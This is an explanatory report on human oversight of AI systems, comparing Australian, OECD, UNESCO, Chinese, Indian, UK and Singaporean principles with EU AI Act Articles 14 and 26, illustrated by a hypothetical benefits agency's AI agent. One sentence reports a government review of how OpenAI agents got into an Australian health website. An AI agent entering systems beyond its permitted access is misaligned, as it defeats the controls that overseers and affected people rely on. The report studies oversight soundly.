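# Human control of AI systems: what oversight rules require, and how they handle autonomy, monitoring and override

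## What it means for people to control an AI system

People control an AI system when they can actually determine what it does. An AI system here means software that turns data into predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and sometimes acts on them. National AI principles and a growing number of laws require that people keep control of systems that can do serious harm, such as those that score job applicants, read medical scans or decide who receives public money. Most of these rules use the term "human oversight" for the arrangements for people to watch a system in use and correct or stop it. Oversight is meant to give people control, but it does not always do so.

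People have supervised automatic machinery in aviation, nuclear power and industry for decades, and researchers have studied how they do it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, draw on that research and argue that AI makes supervision harder because the systems are complex and opaque, their performance can drift after release, and some now act over many steps on their own. They also observe that proposals for human oversight typically don't specify what it should involve.

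### A benefits agency and its AI system

A public agency that pays disability benefits might buy an AI system to help with claims. In the first year, the system recommends whether to grant or refuse each claim, and an official decides. In the second year, the system decides, while officials follow the results on a screen and can reverse any decision they think is wrong. In the third year, the agency replaces the system with an AI agent, which plans and carries out several steps with software tools to reach a goal. The agent collects missing records, decides the claim, orders the payment and writes to the claimant.

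The company that developed the system and supplies it under its own name is the provider. The agency is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. An agency that wrote its own software would be both provider and deployer. The person the agency assigns to watch the system and intervene is the overseer. The claimant is the affected person, who bears the result and normally had no part in choosing the system.

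These parties have very unequal power over outcomes. An overseer may be able to change the outcome of one claim, while a provider that updates the underlying model can change how every later claim is handled, both at this agency and at the provider's other customers. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) similarly places the deployer's whole cycle of setting up, using and inspecting a system within a longer period during which the provider remains responsible for its design and updates.

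### Oversight, control, involvement and accountability

Suppose that in the first year one official signs the system's recommendations without reading them. She is involved in every decision, since no claim goes through without her signature. She is accountable, because she must answer for decisions that turn out badly. But she does not control the outcomes, which would be the same if a machine did the signing.

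Even a diligent reviewer may fail to check an AI system's outputs properly. A legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries articles by law firms, describes a reviewer who has the formal right to reject an output but must clear several hundred items by the end of the day. With 300 claims and a working day of seven and a half hours, she would have 90 seconds for each. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking, can also lead her to accept outputs she should reject. The commentary recommends distinguishing between the control that a policy states, the mechanism that makes it work, and the evidence that it did work. "An official reviews every decision" is a stated control. Whether it works depends on the official's training, her time, what the screen shows her and whether her superiors tolerate refusals. Her signature proves only that she signed, so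 it is weak evidence that these conditions were met.

People can also control a system without taking part in its individual decisions. Before the agent starts work, the agency's managers might forbid it to pay more than 2,000 euros on any claim or to refuse a claim on medical grounds, and build both limits into the payment software. They have then determined part of what happens to each claim, even though nobody looks at it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), which compares the uses of "oversight" and "control", gives the example of the fuel injector pump, which works too fast for anyone to supervise and which engineers control entirely through its design. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, drawing on management theory about delegation. A manager who hands over a task keeps control of it largely by setting the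 terms beforehand and learning from the results afterwards. Manheim and Homewood stress that limits set in advance are enough without human oversight only where somebody has worked out the situations in which they must hold. This is feasible for a pump but much less so for an agent that reads free-text letters from claimants.

A person can also oversee a system without controlling it. For example, a team leader at the agency might see in a weekly report that refusals in one district have doubled, but have no authority to suspend the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) repeats an earlier proposal that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions: causal power over the system, epistemic access (she can know what is going on), self-control, and fitting intentions (roughly, she is willing to do the job attentively). The team leader lacks causal power.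 The official who signs without reading has some causal power, at least on paper, but doesn't use her epistemic access.

The person held accountable for an AI system may not be the one who controls it. Legal scholars use the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame for a system that he or she had no real ability to influence. The opposite also happens. An engineer at the provider who changes the threshold for refusals may decide thousands of claims without any claimant learning the engineer's name. Gaube and colleagues regard giving people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm as the most serious failure of oversight, because it creates an illusion of control.

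Writers do not all define "control" and "oversight" the same way. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for operational measures taken before or during a system's use to prevent failures, and "oversight" for later review and policy-level work. By their definitions, an official who watches decisions live and blocks the bad ones exercises control. Baum and Laux would consider her a prime example of an overseer, provided that she has the preparation and the means to reduce the risk substantially. When a rule requires "oversight", the label matters less than whether its drafters meant a person who can prevent a wrong refusal or one who discovers it in an audit six months later.

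### In, on and out of the loop

The most common terms for a person's position relative to a system refer to a loop, the repeated cycle in which the system takes in data, produces an output and starts again. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts by itself and nobody is in a position to step in at the time.

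The first two differ in what happens if the official stays at home. In the agency's first year the claims would pile up, so she was in the loop, whereas in the second year the system would go on deciding them, so she was on the loop. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate, which nothing passes until someone opens it, and the second to a switch, which changes the course of a process that otherwise runs on. They add that a required sign-off remains a gate however routine it becomes, so an official who signs without reading is still in the loop, though they don't consider her an overseer. They also argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect claimants better than a perfunctory one in it. This argument is sound but conceptual. Whether people who watch a mostly reliable system notice its errors has to be tested in experiments.

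The ride-hailing company Grab used a human-out-of-the-loop approach to match drivers with passengers. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which Singapore's data protection authority, the PDPC, published in 2020, reports that Grab had to make more than 5,000 matches a minute. Grab reasoned that no person could review allocations at that rate and that a poor match seldom endangers anyone, so it let the model allocate trips alone and had staff continuously review the model's performance. The benefits agency could make the same argument about volume but hardly the one about harm, since a wrongly refused claimant may be unable to pay the rent.

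Writers use these terms inconsistently. The Singapore framework uses "over the loop" where most writers use "on the loop". Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* quotes the 2019 guidelines of the Commission's expert group, which defined human in the loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle. By that definition, the second-year official, who can reverse any decision but need not look at it, would be in the loop. Baum and Laux would count Grab's reviewers, who influence later allocations but not the present one, as humans on the loop who act with a delay. A company that reports "a human in the loop" therefore tells its customers little unless it also says whether the system waits for that person before acting.

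The position can also vary within a single system. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency before anyone could react. The agency might set up its agent the same way: payments wait for an official's approval, letters go out unless someone holds them back, and requests for medical records go out unmonitored. A person's approval of one step would then not show that anyone approved the others. The commentary on Mondaq warns that a person who approves an agent's objective at the outset may not have approved the data it consulted, the messages it sent or the transactions it carried out. An official who tells the agent to "settle this claim" may have approved only that objective.

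### What an agent may do and how freely it may choose

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates two things that people often treat as one when they call a system "autonomous". An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on the tools it can use and its permissions on those tools. Its autonomy, in the framework's narrower sense, is how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people take part.

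An agent's freedom and its range vary independently. The agency could let its agent search every claim file, choose its own line of inquiry and report suspected mistakes, but give it no means to alter a file or contact anyone. That agent would have great freedom within a small range. Another agent would have a large range and very little freedom if it could order payments and send letters but had to follow a fixed procedure and obtain a signature at each step. An agent that can use an ordinary computer and browser has a much larger range than one with a few purpose-built tools, because it can do nearly anything a clerk could do on the same computer.

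An agent's scope of action and its autonomy affect risk differently. IMDA lists the scope of an agent's actions, and whether anyone can undo them, among the factors that determine how severe a failure would be, and lists autonomy among those that determine how likely a failure is. If the agency withdraws the permission to make payments, the worst possible mistake becomes smaller. If it writes a stricter procedure, mistakes should become rarer, but a mistaken payment costs as much as before. An agency worried about a single ruinous error should therefore look at permissions before instructions or additional reviewers.

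### Why rules ask for a person

Legislators seldom say what they want the person to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine possible roles for the human, some of which have little to do with better decisions. A person may be there to slow the system down, or merely to show that somebody did something about the risk. Arguments for human control rely mostly on four of the nine roles, and these four require different arrangements at the agency.

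The most familiar purpose of human control is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system named MiDAS to detect fraud. It flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check, and, when no answer came, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent, as Crootof and colleagues recount. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44 per cent of the fraud findings were still wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap between the two rates does not measure how much the reviewers helped, but the second rate shows that review can leave many errors in place. To catch errors, reviewers need enough evidence and time to disagree with the system. Someone also needs to examine decisions in bulk, because a bias against one group of claimants is rarely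 visible in a single file.

Respect for the dignity and rights of the person affected by a decision is a separate reason for human control, and it would apply even if the system made no errors. In its strong form, the argument is that a machine's decision on a serious matter reduces a claimant to a set of data, so having a human decision-maker is valuable in itself. This would require a human in the loop for every serious decision, even if that made decisions slower or less accurate. In the weaker form, a human matters because they can hear the claimant's side and take account of unusual circumstances. An official whom claimants can reach after a refusal, and who has the authority to change it, would meet this requirement without having to read undisputed claims.

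Rules may also require a person so that someone remains answerable. Crootof and colleagues consider it legitimate to hold a person responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. At the agency, the director who chose the system and can withdraw it fits that description better than the official with 90 seconds per claim, even though the director sees no claims. Answerability requires records and a named person with real authority. An extra signature on each file may weaken it by giving more senior people someone else to blame.

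Finally, people want to be able to stop a system that has gone wrong. This requires someone on duty with authority over the whole agent, though that person need not understand disability law or have read any claims. Being able to stop the system matters far more in the third year than in the first. In the first year, a faulty recommendation still had to go through an official, but an agent that pays claims and writes letters can repeat a mistake across thousands of claims overnight. The agency must also keep staff who can process claims by hand, since claimants need their money while the agent is off.

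## Human oversight in national and international AI principles

Many official texts that call for human oversight are statements of principle, which an organisation can ignore without a legal penalty. They still matter because lawmakers often start from their wording. How much a principle requires depends largely on its verb. An agency that must "enable" oversight complies once an official can reject a recommendation, even if she never does, whereas a requirement that people "validate" decisions means somebody has to look at them.

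Since 2019, Australia's government has published three versions of a human oversight principle for organisations in general, and in 2024 it proposed making one of them law.

### Australia's three versions

*Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists eight voluntary principles for business and government. The last, on accountability, covers human oversight. The people responsible for each phase of a system's life should be identifiable, and human oversight "should be enabled". The department does not set a level of human control or oversight. Whoever is accountable for a decision must consider what level suits the system.

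The contestability principle, which concerns people's ability to challenge a system's results, has stricter wording on oversight. For decisions that significantly affect rights, the department wanted "an effective system of oversight, which makes appropriate use of human judgment". It also wanted systems that significantly affect a person's rights to be open to external review.

In 2024 the government moved from stating values to setting out procedures, with a Voluntary AI Safety Standard for organisations that use AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails* sets out the standard's ten practices in full. Under Guardrail 5, organisations should enable human control or intervention to achieve "meaningful human oversight", a phrase largely defined by the eight actions listed under it. The organisation should make a competent person accountable for each system and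 give them the necessary tools and resources and enough authority to intervene. Before the system goes live, the organisation should document the skills, oversight, intervention and monitoring it will need, and it should reassess these requirements later. It should train both the users and the people who run the system. An agency that buys its system should agree with the supplier on who oversees what, and put this in the contract.

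One of the other guardrails warns that users may rely too heavily on a system's outputs, and that this risk can change as they become familiar with the system. Another says that high-impact decisions "may warrant direct human oversight", which is one of the few places where the standard ties the human's role to the stakes.

The standard created no legal duties, but it was written with a law in mind. According to several passages, organisations' records might later be used in conformity assessments, which are formal checks that a system meets legal requirements. In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed ten mandatory guardrails, which would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take specific steps throughout a system's life. The consultation ran for a month, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October (Ornelas, Gordon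 and Mellis, 2024, *Taking responsibility*). The Australian Human Rights Commission argued for a dedicated AI Act in its submission, which it summarises in *Guardrails for High-risk AI*. It pointed out that Australia has no human rights act, so any definition of "high-risk" would have to refer expressly to domestic and international human rights law.

On 21 October 2025, before deciding on the proposal, the government replaced the voluntary text again with new voluntary guidance in two versions. The short "Foundations" version of the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) explains that the centre condensed the ten guardrails into six practices and now addresses developers as well as deployers. The detailed version, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) with implementation practices, calls the sixth practice "Maintain human control". Under this practice,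 the person who oversees a system should know how to do so and how to override the system if something goes wrong.

Developers are to build in ways to intervene, including ways to pause a system and limit its access to tools where new capabilities emerge. Anyone who oversees or uses the system should receive training on its limits, how it fails and when to step in. The law firm Allens gives similar advice in *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025): "Build in human override points". The benefits agency could add an override point even with software it cannot alter, for example by holding each refusal letter for a day so that an official can withdraw it.

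Half of the practice concerns taking a system out of use, which guardrail 5 did not cover. An organisation should establish beforehand what would justify ending a system's use, who would manage the process and which other systems depend on that system. It should also keep another way to perform critical functions.

### What became of the mandatory guardrails

On 2 December 2025 the government released a National AI Plan. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), uses existing, largely technology-neutral law as the foundation and leaves AI harms to each sector's regulators. The chapter doesn't mention the mandatory guardrails.

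Commentators disagreed on whether the government had abandoned the proposal. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote both that the government had "dumped" the guardrails and that it was pausing work on them. The legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, saw a major reversal and a confirmation that the guardrails would not become law. Either way, the proposal put deployers under no duty to provide human oversight.

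As of November 2026, the voluntary guidance from October 2025 is Australia's current national text on human oversight for organisations in general. The department still hosts the 2019 principles and the ten guardrails, but both pages open with a notice that the new guidance "evolves" them, and the department describes the principles in the past tense. A company that cites the principles is citing an outdated text, though hardly a rejected one, because the National AI Centre says its six practices align with them. Federal agencies have additional instructions. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that the Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technical standards for these agencies, has issued best-practice advice on AI agents.

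Australia is again discussing binding rules, but for different companies. On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced Australian Standards for AI, with legislation to follow early in 2027, according to Sinha and Maguire (2026), in *Australian PM announces national AI framework, legislation expected in 2027*. The unit that is due to draft them started work the same day, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes the unit's task mainly in terms of data centres, energy, water and copyright.

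On 10 November Albanese added plans for "mandatory" safeguards and a new safety regulator, as The Straits Times reported in *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The same day, the government released the findings of a review into how OpenAI agents had got into an Australian government health website. The safeguards would apply to "frontier AI" companies, which develop the most advanced models. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties, including security controls, independent evaluation of models and rapid reporting of incidents. None would require a benefits agency, bank or hospital to have a person oversee the AI system it uses. The government has not yet published a draft law or a starting date.

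### International principles and those of China, India and the United Kingdom

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in 2019 and revised it in May 2024. The 2019 text listed a "capacity for human determination" among its safeguards. The revised text instead lists a "capacity for human agency and oversight", including for uses outside a system's intended purpose and for deliberate or accidental misuse. It adds that if a system risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour, it should be possible to override, repair or decommission the system safely.

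Different people would hold these powers at the benefits agency. An official overrides the system when she pays a claim that it refused. Only an engineer, probably at the provider, can repair it, and only a senior manager can decide to stop using it. The OECD does not assign the powers to any of them in particular, but addresses "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in a system's life.

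UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, is firmer about when a person must decide. Its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021, allows people to cede control to a system in limited contexts, as long as the choice to do so remains theirs. But if a decision is irreversible or hard to reverse, or may involve life and death, a human should make the final determination. UNESCO also counts public oversight as human oversight, which would include a parliamentary committee's examination of the benefits system.

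China's Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, which a government expert committee issued in September 2021, give people the right to refuse an AI service, and at any time to withdraw from an interaction with AI or suspend an AI system. The norms don't specify which people. A claimant might reasonably refuse to deal with an agency's system, but she could hardly have a right to suspend it for everybody else. The right to suspend makes more sense as a power of the organisation that runs the system, which would be close to what the OECD wants. A Chinese standards committee published a more technical AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024. Its second version, from September 2025, adds the prevention of loss of control to its guiding principles, which shifts the focus from the user's freedom to refuse to the operator's ability to restrain an advanced system.

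India's AI Governance Guidelines, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published in November 2025, cover human oversight much more briefly in their principles. One of the seven principles, "People First", calls for human-centric design, human oversight and human empowerment. It does not specify who should oversee what, so an organisation would have to work that out itself.

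The AI Playbook for the UK Government (2025) is a practical manual for civil servants. Its fourth principle is to have meaningful human control "at the right stages". Under this principle, people should validate any high-risk decision that AI influences. Nobody can review a chatbot's answers in real time, so human control of such tools relies on full testing before release and regular checks once they are live.

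### Choosing the human's role by risk

Most of these texts say that oversight should suit the context. Singapore's 2020 framework, from the PDPC, gives organisations a method for choosing it. An organisation rates the probability and the severity of harm to the person concerned as high or low, which gives a matrix with four cells. It then uses this rating to decide whether to place a person in the loop, over the loop (also called on the loop) or out of the loop. An online shop's product recommendations would rate low on both scales, since the worst result is an unwanted suggestion, so the shop could leave people out of the loop. The PDPC also tells organisations to consider whether the harm is reversible and whether involving a person is feasible. Grab said it was not feasible for its ride matching.

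The method would give the benefits agency a less clear answer. A wrongful refusal is severe but may be improbable. Suppose the system wrongly refuses one claim in 200. Under the matrix, the agency could justify either having only a supervisor, because errors are rare, or requiring an official's approval every time, because they are grave. Rating a single decision also leaves out the total number of errors. At 40,000 claims a year, the same error rate means 200 people wrongly refused.

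The PDPC bases the human's role on the possible harm, whereas the National AI Centre's guidance for Australia lists a system's autonomy among the factors that raise its risk. The guidance describes autonomous operation as "independent of meaningful human engagement or oversight", and adds that the risk grows when a failure goes undiscovered for a long time. By that description, the agency's first-year system runs autonomously whenever the official signs without reading, even though the system formally only makes recommendations.

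An agency that uses both methods should therefore rate the possible harm before it counts human review as a safeguard. Otherwise, it could rate a system low-risk because an official signs every decision, and then conclude from that rating that nobody needs to actually review the decisions.

| Text | Who must oversee | At what stage | With what power | Does the degree depend on risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
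| Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2019 principles | Those responsible for each phase | Whole life of the system | Unspecified, but human judgement where rights are at stake | Yes, the "appropriate" level |
| Department of Industry, Science and Resources, guardrail 5 (2024) | A competent, accountable person for each system | Whole life, with requirements written before use | Authority to oversee and intervene | Partly, "as needed" |
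| National AI Centre, practice 6 (2025) | Trained overseers, with means that developers build | Whole life, including retirement | Intervene, override, shut down | Yes, through a general risk-based approach |
| OECD, revised 2024 | "AI actors" | Whole life | Override, repair, decommission | Yes, according to context |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Individuals and the public | Whole life | Final determination in grave cases | Yes, especially for irreversible effects |
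| China, 2021 norms | "Humans", unspecified | At any time | Refuse, withdraw, suspend | No |
| India, "People First" (2025) | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| UK Playbook, 2025 | Government teams that use AI | The "right stages" | Validate high-risk decisions, intervene | Yes |
| Singapore, 2020 | Whoever the organisation assigns | Before, during or after the decision, by role | Approve, take over, or neither | Yes, by probability and severity of harm |

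Guardrail 5 is the clearest about who oversees a system, because it assigns an accountable person to each one. Several of the others describe a power in some detail but don't specify who holds it.

### Would unread approvals breach the principles?

An agency can breach a voluntary principle only in the sense that it could no longer honestly claim to follow it. The texts differ on whether an agency could still make that claim if its officials signed recommendations without reading them.

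The UK Playbook applies most clearly, because refusing disability benefit is surely a high-risk decision and an official who has not read a recommendation has not validated it. Australia's 2019 sentence about decisions that affect rights leads to the same result, since a review that nobody performs is not effective and uses no human judgement. Under UNESCO's Recommendation, the answer depends on whether a refusal is hard to reverse. A tribunal can restore the payments a year later, but not a flat that the claimant has lost in the meantime. On that reading, a human should have made the final determination, and signing a recommendation without reading it hardly counts as making one.

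Guardrail 5 is a harder case. The agency could appoint an accountable director with full authority, train its officials, document its requirements and sign a good contract with the supplier. It would then have completed nearly all the listed actions without achieving meaningful oversight, which is their purpose. An assessor who only worked through the list might miss a breach that one who considered the purpose would find. Two of the actions could expose the problem. One is to provide the necessary resources, and 90 seconds per claim would probably not be enough. The other is the later evaluation, if the agency carries it out honestly. The 2025 practice has a similar weakness, because an official may know how to override the system and never do it.

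Under the OECD text, the agency could say it has the capacity for oversight and can override the system. Under the Chinese norms, it could say it can suspend the system at any time. India's principle is too general to settle the matter. In Singapore's scheme, the official would formally be in the loop, but she is not active, and the PDPC describes that role as active oversight in which the human keeps full control.

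The principles deal better with an overseer who lacks power. If neither the team leader nor anyone above her could suspend the system, the agency would fall short of guardrail 5, the 2025 practice, the OECD text and the Chinese norms. An outsider could check this fairly easily by asking who has the authority and having that person try the switch. To find out whether officials read what they sign, the outsider would have to study how they work.

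### Flexible wording and its costs

The Australian government defends its approach as flexible, practical and risk-based, and says that it draws on the knowledge of existing regulators. AI systems vary widely, which supports a flexible approach. The National AI Centre contrasts software that suggests when to reorder stock with a tool that ranks job applicants. Requiring a person to approve every output would waste time on stock orders and might still be too weak a safeguard for job applicants, since case-by-case approval seldom reveals bias. The centre also acknowledges that there may be no single organisation in the supply chain that knows or controls everything affecting a system's risk. Detailed duties could therefore fall on an organisation that cannot perform them.

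It is hard to check compliance with a word like "appropriate". The 2024 standard is much more precise on other subjects. It calls for acceptance criteria for the AI system that are "specific, objective and verifiable", with thresholds tied to particular harms. For human oversight, an organisation only has to document its requirements and evaluate them. An auditor at the benefits agency would find the name of the accountable director, some training records and a description of the approval step, and all of these could be in order even if officials were signing pages they had not read.

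Vague wording also causes problems for businesses. The government's plan reports that companies are often unsure about their liability when they adopt AI, and that this can slow responsible innovation. *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, an article from ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, criticises the plan for relying on existing frameworks and argues that predictable regulation helps innovation. It quotes Assistant Minister Andrew Charlton, who called regulatory certainty "one of the important insurance policies we have".

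The case for flexibility is convincing when applied to the human's role, but much less so when applied to whether organisations must show that their oversight works. A principle could let the benefits agency choose whether officials approve decisions beforehand or review them afterwards, and still require it to state in advance what share of deliberately planted errors they should catch, and to publish the result. Small firms would struggle to run such tests for every tool, so the requirement could be limited to systems whose output has "a legal or significant effect on an individual", a criterion already in the guidance. This would cover disability claims but not stock orders.

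## When human oversight is a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for the systems it classes as high-risk. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but this duty does not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the first deadline to 2 December 2027. A system can be high-risk because its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and border control. A system that is a safety component of a product such as a lift, or is itself a product such as a medical device, can also be high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Annex III covers decisions on who may receive essential public benefits, so the disability agency's system would be high-risk in all three years of the example.

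The provider must build a system that people can oversee (Article 14 of the Act), and the deployer must appoint suitable people to oversee it (Article 26).

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

*Article 14*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The agency's system is in use for as long as the agency runs it, so a weekly review of refusals would also count, and nobody has to watch every decision live.

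Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is therefore a backup, and a provider can't use it to excuse a badly tested model. The paragraph also covers misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, a company that sells software to benefits offices can surely foresee that officials with 300 claims a day will sign some without reading them.

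Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The agency's third-year agent, which decides claims and orders payments by itself, would need stronger measures than the first-year system, which only made recommendations. The article does not include a scale of autonomy or a table matching measures to risks, so the provider has to judge which measures are appropriate and defend that judgement later. It can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the provider might program the system to hold back a refusal until an official has opened the medical report, and instruct the agency to have a second official recheck one refusal in twenty.

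Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to decide on
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
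- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

This list covers the overseer's power over the system and her knowledge of it better than her motivation and self-control. An official can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it late in the workday, and a provider might claim that a warning in the manual meets the awareness requirement.

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares the faces of passers-by with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. No other part of Article 14 requires human approval before the deployer acts on a system's output. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, adds that one of the two people may be the operator and that the system's logs may be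 enough to record the checks.

The two-person check has a broad exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate. Police and border authorities have the most obvious uses for the technology, so a country that used the exception fully could remove much of the rule's effect. However, it would have to do this by law, so a police chief who is short of staff cannot decide to skip the second check.

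### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases. If they have reason to think the system may present a serious risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend the system. They must also tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

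The benefits agency can organise its staff and resources as it chooses, as long as it carries out the measures the provider has specified. As a public body, it must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it, and describe in that assessment how people will oversee it.

Several of the failures from the earlier examples would now have an owner:

| What goes wrong | Who has probably failed | Why |
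|---|---|---|
| The screen shows "refuse" with no reasons | Provider | The official cannot interpret the output |
| The software offers no way to reverse a decision | Provider | The official cannot override it |
| The instructions contain no oversight measures for the agency, and the system has none built in | Provider | It must supply at least one of the two |
| The agency lets a system made for recommendations decide alone | Agency | It is ignoring the instructions for use |
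| Nobody who monitors refusals can have the system suspended | Agency | The overseers lack authority |
| The official has 90 seconds per claim | Agency, possibly also the provider | She lacks support, or the provider designed for an unrealistic pace |

The 90-second review time would be the most disputed point. If the provider's instructions set a maximum caseload and the agency exceeds it, the agency is clearly in breach. If the instructions don't cover caseload, a regulator would have to argue that "necessary support" includes time. That seems the better reading, because competence and training are of little use to someone who has no time to open the file, but the Act does not define "support" and no court has yet interpreted it. The provider might share the blame if it knew how benefits offices work but still designed a review that takes ten minutes.

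An agency that wrote its own software would have both sets of duties. The official herself has none under these two articles, because they apply to the organisations.

### What happens after a breach

National market surveillance authorities will enforce most of these duties. They can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A provider that breaches Article 14 or a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures.

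These fines may not apply to a benefits agency. Under the penalty rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, each member state decides to what extent authorities can fine its public bodies. One country might fine an agency for giving its officials only 90 seconds per claim, while another might only order the agency to change its practice.

Supervision becomes more complicated if the third-year agent runs on a general-purpose model. The European Union has now given the European Commission's AI Office supervision of the provider, with some exceptions, when the same company or group develops both the model and the system. The agency would still answer to the national authority. After a wrongful refusal, the AI Office might then investigate the design of the screen while the national authority investigates the official's workload.

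The claimant can complain to the market surveillance authority. She can also ask the agency to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, a right that Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* sets out. She would still need an ordinary appeal to get her payments restored.

### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Before the amendment, the Annex III date was 2 August 2026. The EU justified the delay mainly on the grounds that technical standards were late and national authorities were set up late. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

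If a high-risk system was already on the EU market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A bank could therefore keep an unchanged 2026 credit-scoring system outside these duties indefinitely, but the benefits agency could do so with its first-year system only until August 2030.

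The regulation's recitals apply this grace period to a type and model of system rather than to each copy. If another customer was already using the agent in November 2027, the agency could buy the same unchanged product in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. Articles 14 and 26 would not protect people whose claims were decided in the meantime, though data-protection law already restricts decisions that a machine makes alone.

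Article 14 may not apply in full to products even after August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product legislation already gives equal or better protection. It may then limit the AI Act's requirements, including the one on oversight, for the products that legislation covers. For machinery, the Commission must instead write the relevant requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

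### An official's decision does not make a system low-risk

Human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class, according to draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. This would answer an argument the agency might make in the first year, that its system isn't high-risk because an official takes every decision and the system only advises her. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a consultancy's summary, lists human involvement among the criteria that the draft clarifies, and the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) also notes that the draft covers the role of human oversight.

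The wording of Article 14 of the Act supports this position. It refers expressly to high-risk systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, which would make no sense if a human decision were enough to keep a system out of the high-risk class. The rule also stops an agency from using human review to get a low risk rating and then using that rating to excuse careless review.

The Act exempts some systems that have no material influence on the outcome of a decision, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts incoming claims by date would probably qualify, but a system that assesses a claimant's circumstances and recommends a refusal would not. A system that profiles people never qualifies.

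The European Commission's guidelines are still a draft (*Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). The Commission extended the consultation to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The guidelines won't be binding even after adoption. The section on general principles in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider could reject the Commission's reading, but it would need a good argument to give the regulator.

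### The missing standard and Spain's interim advice

Article 14 contains no measurements, and the Act relies on European standards for technical detail. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has officially published for this purpose, regulators presume that its system meets the corresponding requirement. The standard for human oversight is to be the draft prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency. It was still under development in December 2025, and in July 2026 the EU cited late standards as a reason for delay, so providers cannot yet rely on it for that presumption.

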